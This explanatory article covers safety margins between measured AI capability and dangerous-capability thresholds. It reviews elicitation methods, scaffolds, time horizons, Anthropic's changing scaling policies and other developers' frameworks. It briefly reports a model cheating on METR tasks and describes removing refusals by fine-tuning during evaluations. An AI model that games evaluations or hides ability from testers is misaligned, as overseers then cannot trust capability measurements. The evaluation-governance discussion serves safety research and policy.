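# Safety margins for future elicitation gains in dangerous capability thresholds

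## What an elicitation margin is and why a threshold needs one

An elicitation margin is the gap an AI developer leaves between the level of ability it considers dangerous and the lower, measured level at which it starts to act. The developer strengthens security, restricts access or delays a release while the model still scores below the dangerous level, because people tend to keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training ends. Some sources call the margin a safety buffer.

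The dangerous level is the capability threshold: the level of ability that a developer or regulator considers dangerous without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a typical one. A model crosses it once it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. Of the twelve companies whose policies appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had thresholds of this general sort. (METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

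Developers and outside evaluators check such a threshold with dangerous capability tests, because they can't let a novice build a weapon. These tests include sets of questions, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task, and tasks that the model has to carry out by itself on a computer. In its evaluation protocol of March 2024, METR grades models on tasks of the last kind. They would take a person anywhere from a minute or two to 256 hours, and one of the hardest is to find a vulnerability in a network and write a worm that exploits it.

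How well a model does on a job like that depends on both the model and how the evaluator sets it up. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator puts a program around it, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. The evaluator also chooses the prompts and decides how much computing the model may use at run time. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of the work. Drawing out what a trained model can do in these ways is called elicitation.

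Suppose that in March an evaluator gives a model a large file of payment records and asks it to find duplicate transactions, which requires reconciling currencies and time zones. A third of the way through the file, the model reaches the limit on how much text it can hold, loses track of its early findings and fails. In September another team tries the same model with a scaffold that saves findings to disk and reads them back at every step. This time the model finishes the job, although its weights (the numbers set by training) haven't changed since March.

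Published scores on a harmless benchmark show the same pattern. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a score of 32 for an older scaffold, ReAct, and 71 for a newer one, LATS. It compares that 39-point difference with the 15 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under plain prompting. The comparison is rough because the two differences come from different papers, but a change of scaffold can evidently matter as much as a change of model.

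### Why a test result is a lower bound

Evaluators learn more from a pass than from a fail. A pass shows that the model can do the task, but a fail shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and budget they used. Someone else may have better prompts and tools or a larger budget.

A little notation makes the point exact. Let $f(m,e)$ be the score of model $m$ under elicitation method $e$. Let $S$ be the set of methods that the evaluator tried, and $E$ the larger set that the people the developer worries about could use. Then

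$$\max_{e \in S} f(m,e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} f(m,e).$$

The elicitation gap is the difference between the left side, which is the test result, and the right side, which is the ability that matters for safety. $E$ also grows as people invent new methods, so the gap can widen even if the model does not change.

The inequality holds only if the successes are genuine. A model that has memorised a solution from its training data will score above its real ability, and so will one that guesses well on a badly designed task. Evaluators have to rule these out separately before they can treat the result as a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating measurements of dangerous ability this way, and OpenAI takes the same view in its policy. METR records that OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, but still regards a one-time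 elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A developer cannot try every elicitation method before each decision, because some have not been invented yet and time and money limit how many of the rest it can try. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. A developer running ten such evaluations a year at $2 million each would spend $20 million, and METR estimated that a bill much higher than that might start to be a significant budget item for the smallest frontier companies. If a developer's own team cannot elicit much greater ability in a month, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. METR calls the evidence only moderately good because the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and because general progress in building AI agents may later make methods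 that are laborious now easy.

METR's companion guidelines offer a way to estimate what is within reach without doing all the work first. After some basic elicitation, METR (2024) has evaluators read through the failed runs and sort them by cause:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. The scaffold cuts off the instructions, say, or the model refuses on ethical grounds that a little fine-tuning would remove.
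- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one kind of task and may do harm on another. A model that checks every step and so runs out of budget is an example.

Evaluators may fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success without fixing it. The score therefore includes some elicitation that nobody has carried out. This is a reasonable way to save work, though METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method and called its recommendations informed guesses. Evaluators must try to remove real failures on a set of practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test still count as failures. Such a failure may be a true limit of the model, or it may disappear with next year's scaffold, and evaluators can't always tell which from the transcript. A margin allows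 for the failures that later elicitation might remove.

How much margin a developer needs depends on whether it keeps control of the model's weights. If it keeps the weights and serves the model through its own interface, it can watch what users build and cut off a dangerous enhancement. Davidson and colleagues accept that such monitoring could reduce the need for a margin. Monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public or stolen, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model without the developer seeing.

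### Four things that a gap may cover

A safety margin below a threshold can allow for at least four different things, though developers and regulators often speak of it as a single margin. Mixing these things up causes a good deal of confusion.

Statistical noise is the most familiar source of uncertainty. The same model with the same prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR tracks confidence intervals to account for this. If the 95% interval around a score includes the threshold, the evaluator either runs the tasks again until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold. More runs narrow the interval, but they don't correct the low score that a bad scaffold produces.

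Another part of the gap is missed elicitation, where the evaluator failed to use, or used badly, methods that existed on the day of the test. More skill and effort would have closed this part of the gap, and a second team can check for it by trying to beat the first team's score.

Later elicitation uses methods that people discover after the test. Even a careful evaluator could not find all of them during the test, so they can only be forecast. The forecast has to cover a stated period, because a margin that is large enough for three months may be too small for two years.

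The last case is the next, larger model, where the weights do change. A developer that tests periodically during training wants to know that the model will still be safe at the next test, after more training. METR's protocol allows for this when a developer is deciding whether to build an improved version, for instance one with four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms).

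An elicitation margin should cover only the ability that testing failed to elicit and the ability that later elicitation methods may add. Measurement noise and the next model need their own allowances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The developer sets the capability threshold at 80 hours and acts when a model measures 20. The fourfold gap must also cover noise and further training. The confidence interval around a measurement of 20 hours runs up to 25, and the developer expects the next stretch of training to multiply the horizon by 1.6 before anyone tests again, which could bring it to 40 hours. That leaves only a factor of two for better elicitation. If an outside estimate puts the possible gain from elicitation at threefold, the margin is too small.

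The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, separates some of these items and adds another. Developers that sign it must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation in the tests and, separately, for improvements in capability after the assessment. It must also allow for people circumventing or switching off safeguards, which is unrelated to the model's capability. A signatory could therefore report a large safety margin without revealing how much of it is for elicitation.

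### From early warning to safety margin

The idea grew out of the responsible scaling policies of 2023. In such a policy, a developer states which abilities its current safeguards can handle and what it will do if a model exceeds them. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September, set out the general approach and called for tests that catch early warning signs before a model reaches the limit. A footnote extends "responsible scaling" beyond caution about bigger training runs to cover better tools, prompting, elicitation and fine-tuning. The proposal gave no figure for how early the warning should come, although Anthropic built a buffer into its own policy that year.

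Davidson and colleagues argued explicitly for a margin in December 2023. They reviewed post-training enhancements, their term for techniques that improve a model after its initial training without retraining it from scratch, and found many that were cheap and effective. Because a wide range of people can afford these techniques, a developer cannot count on being the one who finds the next. They concluded that developers could trigger protective measures below the level of ability they had defined as concerning, so that the model would stay under that level even after further enhancement. They suggested that a developer might do this by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model must pass to trigger the measures. They left open how large the buffer should be.

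METR's protocol of March 2024 turned the recommendation into a procedure. The evaluator measures the model, adjusts the score for further scaling or elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Lowering the threshold instead applies the same margin. If later elicitation could multiply a score by $g$, then $g$ times the score reaches the threshold $T$ exactly when the raw score reaches $T/g$. The lower figure, $T/g$, is the alert level, which is the measured level at which the developer acts as if the model may have reached the capability threshold. A developer can use either form but should not use both for the same expected gain, because that would count the gain twice.

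METR also published a short research report to inform the size of what it called the "safety margin" for further enhancements, and its guidelines asked evaluators to declare that any margin they had calculated was sufficient. METR acknowledged that it had no overall mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt it could defend. Sixteen months later, the European Code required signatories to have a margin and to give the regulator details of it in their report on each model.

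### The usable band

A very large margin can hold back useful abilities as well as prevent harm, because dangerous and useful abilities tend to arrive together. In a 2023 proposal, METR made this point about biology, where knowledge that would help a weapon-maker is likely to come alongside knowledge that helps medical research. METR also warned there against evaluations that constantly raise false alarms.

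The conflict is sharpest for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A strong enough model may write researchers' code, run their experiments or look for faults in other models, but a weak one is no use to them. The usable band runs from $L$, the lowest level of ability at which a model helps with this work, up to the capability threshold $T$. A developer with no margin can use models anywhere in this band under its ordinary safeguards. A developer with an alert level $A$ can do so only between $L$ and $A$, which excludes the most capable models in the band. In the invented example above, with an alert level of 20 hours and a threshold of 80, a model that first became useful to researchers at 30 hours would set off the alert before it was any help.

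A model above the alert level may still be usable for research. The threshold marks what is dangerous without stronger safeguards, so a developer that can secure the weights and control access may keep using the model, with some delay and expense. If nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards, the developer loses the use of the model.

The two edges of the band also differ because researchers benefit only from the ability they can draw out of a model now, whereas the margin guards against ability that someone may draw out later. A developer that leaves a margin for gains that never come has given up help with alignment for protection it did not need. If the margin is too small for the gains that do come, the developer is running a dangerous model under safeguards meant for a weaker one.

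## Choosing the unit in which the margin is stated

Developers have stated safety margins as a multiple of effective compute, a lower pass mark on a test, a number of months, or a phrase such as "sufficiently far". The invented example above used a multiple of time horizon. The unit matters because it determines what someone would have to measure to tell whether a margin is too small, and for some units nobody yet knows how to make that measurement.

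The most complete early example is Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (2023), which combined two of these units and gave figures for both. Later revisions of the policy record what happened to them.

### A multiple of effective compute

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It placed its own models at level 2 and promised not to train a level 3 model until it had the security for one. This was hard to guarantee because training continues between tests, so a model could reach level 3 before the next test. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, designed the tests to trigger early, and "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x".

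Most of that factor of six covered the gap between tests. Suppose a model would reach the capability threshold at an effective compute of $C$, so that the tests trigger at $C/6$. A model just below that level can grow fourfold before the next round of tests, which takes it to $4C/6$, or $C/1.5$. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else, and Anthropic also meant to continue training while the tests ran, which would use up some of it. Reading the 6x as an allowance for better elicitation would therefore overestimate that allowance at least fourfold.

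Anthropic dealt with some of the elicitation gap in another part of the policy. It counted a model as level 3 if the model already had the dangerous ability, or could gain it through post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. This is also a kind of margin, measured by what an attacker spends, and an evaluator can easily budget for it. But Anthropic limited the rule to the best techniques it knew of at the time, and a method invented later might cost far less than 1% and still help a great deal. Anthropic seems to have seen this problem, since it suggested that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer to keep up with new elicitation techniques.

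Effective compute is an attractive unit because it puts gains from a bigger model, a better training method and a better scaffold on one scale. The compute-equivalent gain converts a post-training enhancement into this unit. It is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. If a new scaffold helps as much as tripling the training compute would, it uses up a factor of three of the margin.

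It's much harder to know how much ability a factor of six represents. Anthropic described its early tests as triggering at "slightly lower capability levels" than the ones it worried about. Six times the compute may make only a slight difference on some tasks but take a model from failing to succeeding on others. To check the buffer, an evaluator has to predict how well a model with six times the effective compute would do, when that model doesn't exist yet. The evaluator can train smaller models at known compute ratios and extrapolate from them, which works as long as ability rises smoothly.

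Effective compute has a more basic problem as a unit for elicitation gains. Anthropic proposed tracking it through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a set of test data. A better scaffold does not change that loss. A developer that tracked only this loss would see its margin shrink during training, but would miss much of the elicitation gain that the margin was meant to absorb.

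The 6x figure lasted thirteen months. Anthropic's policy history page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 self-review of where the company had fallen short of its own rules. In it, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while ability rose fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

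### A lower pass mark on a test

For autonomous abilities, Anthropic tried to build the buffer into the scoring. It planned to give the model tasks that would take an expert about two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a piece of web software or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server. It would count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The evaluation would trigger once the model passed at least 50% of the tasks, a threshold Anthropic chose to implement the safety buffer.

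One success in ten tries is a little different from a 10% success rate. If a model succeeds on any single try with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, it passes the task with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

A model with a true success rate of 10% therefore passes a task about 65% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% passes about 40% of the time. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, so a model had to pass three of them. A model with a 10% success rate on every task would trigger the evaluation about 77% of the time, and one with a 5% rate about 32% of the time. The rule was strict by design, and whether a model near the threshold triggered it depended a good deal on chance.

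A pass mark is easy to use because the evaluator just runs the tasks and counts the successes, without needing a theory of how ability grows with compute. The result also reflects better elicitation. If a new scaffold raises the success rate from 2% to 8%, the evaluator can see the model getting closer to the alert level.

We can't work out from the count alone how far the alert level is from danger. Anthropic didn't show how half the tasks corresponds to a sixfold difference in effective compute, and the true difference could have been twofold or twentyfold. In the policy, Anthropic also used a 50% success rate on the same tasks to define the level 3 autonomous ability itself. The figure was therefore both the alert level and part of the capability threshold, which leaves no distance between them to measure.

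A low pass mark also gives no warning of a sudden gain. The model in the earlier payment-records example would have scored zero out of ten in March, because every attempt hit the same memory limit, and might have scored nine out of ten in September. Anthropic's precaution was to have a person read the transcripts for failures that a change of scaffold or training might fix, which helps if that person recognises the fix.

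The tasks can also change. Anthropic expected substantial changes to its own, and by October 2024 it had replaced the placeholders in its autonomy tests. If a developer switches to harder tasks and keeps the mark at 50%, the margin shrinks even though the figure in the policy stays the same. Scores are comparable over time only if the developer calibrates the new tasks against the old ones.

### A multiple of time horizon

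Time horizons promise to solve part of this problem, because they put tasks of different difficulty on a common scale of hours. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer.

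The curve also lets a developer convert a pass mark into a multiple of the time horizon. A model has a 10% chance of success on a task $9^{1/\beta}$ times as long as its horizon, where $\beta$ is the slope of the curve. With $\beta=1$, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on an 80-hour task has a horizon of about 9 hours, so an alert at 10% leaves a ninefold margin. With $\beta=2$ the margin is only threefold, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is 81-fold. Two developers with the same pass mark may therefore have very different margins if their slopes differ, and neither has to publish its slope.

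A margin stated in hours of task length is easier to understand than one stated in effective compute, and fairly easy to relate to a threat. If an attack would take a skilled person two weeks, a developer can ask how close its model is to completing two-week tasks. But a fourfold margin means the same thing across the scale only if going from 1 hour to 4 takes about as much improvement as going from 20 hours to 80.

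There are good reasons to doubt that a fixed multiple of task length gives the same protection everywhere on the scale. A scaffold that saves findings to disk does almost nothing for a ten-minute task but may determine whether a model can finish one that takes a week. If an evaluator measures the gain from such a scaffold on short tasks, finds a factor of 1.2 and applies it at 20 hours, the margin will be too small. Doublings may also become easier towards the top of the scale, because a model that can manage a month of work may need few new skills to manage a year of it. In that case, a fourfold margin gives less protection there.

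The scale also needs tasks that the model fails, because the curve crosses 50% where successes and failures are mixed. Once a model completes nearly everything in the test set, the crossing point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on a handful of failures, any of which may come from a faulty task. In May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The alert level in the invented example was 20 hours, so a developer could not have told confidently whether a model had reached it.

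METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show how much a time horizon can depend on the scoring rule. METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. With the hypothetical alert level of 20 hours and threshold of 80 hours, the first figure puts the model below the alert level, the second puts it between the two, and the third puts it far above both. A fourfold margin is too small to cover scoring differences that change the result by a factor of more than 20.

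Longer tasks would extend the scale, but writing and checking tasks that take a person several weeks is slow and expensive. Until such tasks exist, a developer whose model saturates the test knows only that the model's horizon is above the measurable range. That result can still trigger an alert level within the range, but it can't show that the model is safely below a threshold above it.

### A period of expected progress

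A margin can also be stated as a length of time, so that the developer acts when it expects a model to reach the threshold within, say, six months. This makes planning easier because safeguards take months to build. Time also provides a common unit for domains that have no common test, such as biology and hacking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, partly used calendar time as its unit. It required a comprehensive new assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic counted the methods in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for their effect. This rule set a testing interval, not a margin, but it shows that Anthropic had stopped trying to measure later elicitation on the compute scale.

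To convert a margin in months into a gain in capability, a developer has to assume the right rate of progress. In a footnote to the same version, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a further factor of 2.8 a year and post-training enhancements a factor of 3, which it called an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year.

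On those figures, the old sixfold buffer covered about six months of all progress combined, or about twenty months of post-training enhancement alone. Only the post-training rate is relevant to a model whose weights are already fixed, since nobody is adding training compute or better pretraining algorithms to it. The combined rate matters when a developer is planning its next model. A policy with a "six-month margin" that doesn't specify the rate could mean a factor of 5.9 or 1.7.

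A margin stated in months becomes inaccurate when the pace of progress changes. If progress doubles in speed, the margin of ability that a developer set aside for six months is used up in three, and nothing in the policy text shows this. The developer can correct for the change by re-estimating the rate of progress, but then it needs a measure of ability after all.

### A verbal standard

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the 6x buffer with a qualitative requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each capability threshold. The changes recorded for versions 2.1 and 2.2 left this wording in place.

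The later text was more precise about elicitation than the number had been. It required Anthropic to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", where widely accessible meant available to a moderately resourced group without custom infrastructure or confidential information. A footnote explained that the assessment had to leave headroom for the possibility that someone would modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it, in the months after testing. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how far elicitation would improve results before the next comprehensive test. If it could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.

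So version 2.2 named the right risk and put the burden of proof on the developer. It also kept a concrete early marker for its thresholds on automated AI research, where Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet perform a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. But the policy did not set a pass mark for those tasks or specify how far below a threshold counted as "sufficiently far".

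Anthropic gave a fair reason for the change, which was that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer it should require. A figure that nobody can measure may give false assurance. The figure was still useful, because without it Anthropic could not have reported in 2024 that some of its tests fell short of the 6x buffer. Under the new wording, the same tests and rough predictions might well have counted as compliance.

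A margin stated in words also becomes harder to apply as models get closer to the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but wrote in the same announcement that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so that it would not be relying on the assessment alone. This was sensible, but outsiders still could not tell how much of the margin was left.

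Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic explained that it could not give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations would settle whether a model had passed a threshold. The new policy drops the requirement to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect that July, mentions the 6x buffer only in its record of past changes.

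The thresholds themselves are still partly anticipatory. The sabotage threshold applies as soon as it is plausible that AI systems could carry out sabotage. The automated research threshold applies if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation, on a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. The word "expect" partly serves as a margin, since it lets Anthropic act before the doubling has happened. But Anthropic did not specify how far ahead the expected doubling can be, so one expected next month and one expected in two years could both count.

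Anthropic soon relied on that word. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November 2026 to say it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the 9 November system card for its newest model, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

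In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the amendment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR could say no more than "plausible" even with extensive access to non-public data. If a well-informed reviewer can't settle whether a model has reached the threshold, it will have even more trouble judging whether a model is "sufficiently far" below it.

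Dropping a promise that a developer can't keep has some merit. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better on balance than commitments a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI was writing about the rewrite as a whole, but both points apply to the numerical buffer.

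### What other developers state

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to combining an alert level with a margin. The company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If the rate of progress suggests that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. In effect, the buffer is the period of expected progress until the next test, but the framework gives no figure for it in months or in ability.

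OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold and should be assessed more deeply. OpenAI treats elicitation results as a lower bound but doesn't state how far below the capability threshold an indicative score should lie.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has a similar first stage, called a leading indicator assessment. Models that stand out in this assessment go on to deeper tests, where evaluators are supposed to match the elicitation resources of realistic attackers. This addresses the risk of missing capabilities that can already be elicited, but it includes no margin for elicitation methods developed later.

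Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set its alert level as a benchmark score in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024). It committed to developing a full set of dangerous capability evaluations once its models exceeded 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Anyone with access to a model could check whether it had passed this level. But Magic had not yet defined the capability threshold, so the margin between the alert level and the threshold could not be measured.

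| Developer | States | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A number | A 6x buffer in effective compute; a task counts as passed at one success in ten tries; half the tasks trigger the evaluation |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | A principle | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 and 3.4 (2026) | Nothing on distance | A "strong argument" for safety at the threshold; in version 3.4, the threshold for automated research also covers expected progress |
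| Google DeepMind (2025) | A principle | An alert threshold with an adequate safety buffer before the next test |
| OpenAI (2025) | A principle | Indicative test scores that lead to deeper assessment; elicitation results treated as a lower bound |
| Microsoft (2025) | A principle | Leading indicators that lead to deeper tests |
| Magic (2024) | A number | New evaluations once a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench |

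None of these developers gives a number for later elicitation gains alone. Anthropic's 6x was mainly for training between tests, and Magic's 50% was a trigger for developing evaluations. The European Code requires signatories to describe their margins to the regulator, so some developers may have unpublished figures.

A developer that wanted to publish a margin would probably do best to use two units. It could state the alert level as a score on a named and calibrated set of tasks, because that is what an evaluator can measure. It could state the elicitation allowance as a factor over a fixed period, for example "a threefold gain in time horizon within twelve months". Someone could then test the same weights a year later with the best new methods and find out whether the allowance had been large enough, which they could not do if the margin were stated only as "sufficiently far".

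## Estimating how much later elicitation could add

An allowance such as "a threefold gain in time horizon within twelve months" needs evidence. One way to get it is to keep a model's weights fixed, apply methods that the first evaluator skipped or did not yet have, and measure how much the score rises. Researchers have made such estimates since 2023, and the results range from no gain to a factor of several thousand. Much of the spread comes from differences in starting point, because a model not yet prepared for a task has far more to gain than one its developer has already tuned for it.

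### The compute-equivalent gain

In principle, Davidson and colleagues calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement.
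4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Estimating $C'$ is difficult because a larger model of the right size rarely exists. Davidson and colleagues therefore searched published papers for small enhanced models that had outperformed larger models without enhancements.

One of their cases concerns mathematical word problems. Researchers had a model with 6 billion parameters attempt 7,500 practice problems, 100 times each. They then fine-tuned the model into a "verifier" that predicts which solutions are correct, using about 0.05% of the original training compute. In the test, the original small model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same problems but ran without a verifier.

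Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed only because of their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about 26. Since the small model did better than the large one, $C'$ must be more than 26 times $C$. Most of their other figures are also lower bounds. However, the enhancement, which involved writing and rating 100 solutions, took about 200 times as much computing per problem as writing one.

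Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and several were above 20. The gain from a single enhancement varied widely between tasks. Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools produced a gain of more than 20 on questions of fact and arithmetic, but none on translation, although one of the tools was a translator. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 when human raters compared the answers, but none on many standard language tests. A developer can't derive a single allowance from figures like these without first deciding which tasks matter.

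Davidson and colleagues also gave reasons to distrust the individual numbers. They ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have reported the benchmarks on which each method did well. Some of the larger models were weak baselines. One with 540 billion parameters had been trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier for a smaller enhanced model to match. They found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate for the same prompting method with newer models.

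The conversion also produces enormous factors wherever extra training compute does little to improve the score. The 39-point difference between the scaffolds ReAct and LATS, from the opening section, is an example. If ten times the compute buys 15 points, then 39 points correspond to

$$10^{39/15} \approx 400.$$

The estimate of 400 comes from extrapolating a line through two data points, and Davidson and colleagues called it very uncertain. A similar extrapolation on one mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million. They thought some of the method's estimates were implausibly high.

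The gain from an enhancement also changes with model size. Larger models often benefit more, so a factor measured on a small model may be too low for a larger successor. Gains from different enhancements may also not multiply. Five enhancements with a factor of 5 each would give a combined factor of 3,125 if they did, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true total would be much lower. In one of their cases, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers gave a factor of about 5 on each of two benchmarks. Adding majority voting, where the model submits the most common of many answers, raised the estimate to 6 on one and 12 on the other. Few papers report enhancements both singly and together, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

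Two researchers working with SaferAI, Eli and Joel, later used these gains to try to estimate a trend over time, which a developer would need to set a twelve-month allowance. Their estimated rates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended new experiments, preferably on tests related to dangerous abilities.

### METR's experiment on GPT-4

An experiment METR published in 2024 avoids some of these problems because it followed one family of models through successive improvements on one set of tasks. The 195 tasks, in 12 groups, included short programming problems, repairs to faulty servers and questions that required browsing the web. METR believed that none of the tasks had appeared in the models' training data.

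It started with a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained, in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. It then tested the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023, and finally kept the June version and improved the scaffold. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

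OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements raised the rate only from 30% to 38%. Both figures had an uncertainty of six points either way, so the difference was not statistically significant.

The time-horizon curve from the previous section gives a rough idea of what these gains mean for a margin. Rearranged, it gives the horizon as

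$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If all the tasks had the same length $t$ and the slope $\beta$ were 1, a rise from 5% to 30% would multiply the horizon by about 8, and a rise from 30% to 38% by about 1.4. METR's tasks varied in length, so these factors are only illustrative, but they show how much the estimated gain depends on whether the developer has already done its own post-training when the evaluator takes the first score.

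A developer that relied on Davidson and colleagues would leave a margin of at least fivefold in compute, while one that relied on METR might leave very little. The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Many of the large gains in the 2023 survey came from models with little tuning for the task, as did the jump from 5% to 30%. METR also averaged over many kinds of task, which dilutes the effect of an enhancement that helps with only one. The average can therefore understate the gain for someone who wants a model for a single dangerous purpose.

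Despite its small result, METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and it left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably put less work into the skills that matter for dangerous tasks.

Both studies are out of date because they tested models from 2023 or earlier, which could make little use of a long run. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and found that success had levelled off by that point. Some current models are still improving at a hundred times that budget.

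### Larger budgets on current models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has done much of the recent work on this. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular and published in March 2026, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking tests. A larger study published that June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same scaffold throughout.

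The changes were all simple. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the text grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written (compaction). The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved.

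| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
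| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

These are averages over the six models, in percentage points. The gains in the two columns come from the same runs and overlap, so they can't be added. The averages are also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±11 points for the FrontierMath figure, which is based on only 12 problems.

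On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget barely raised scores, but letting the models submit more than once added 14 points. An evaluator who had tried only the larger budget might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

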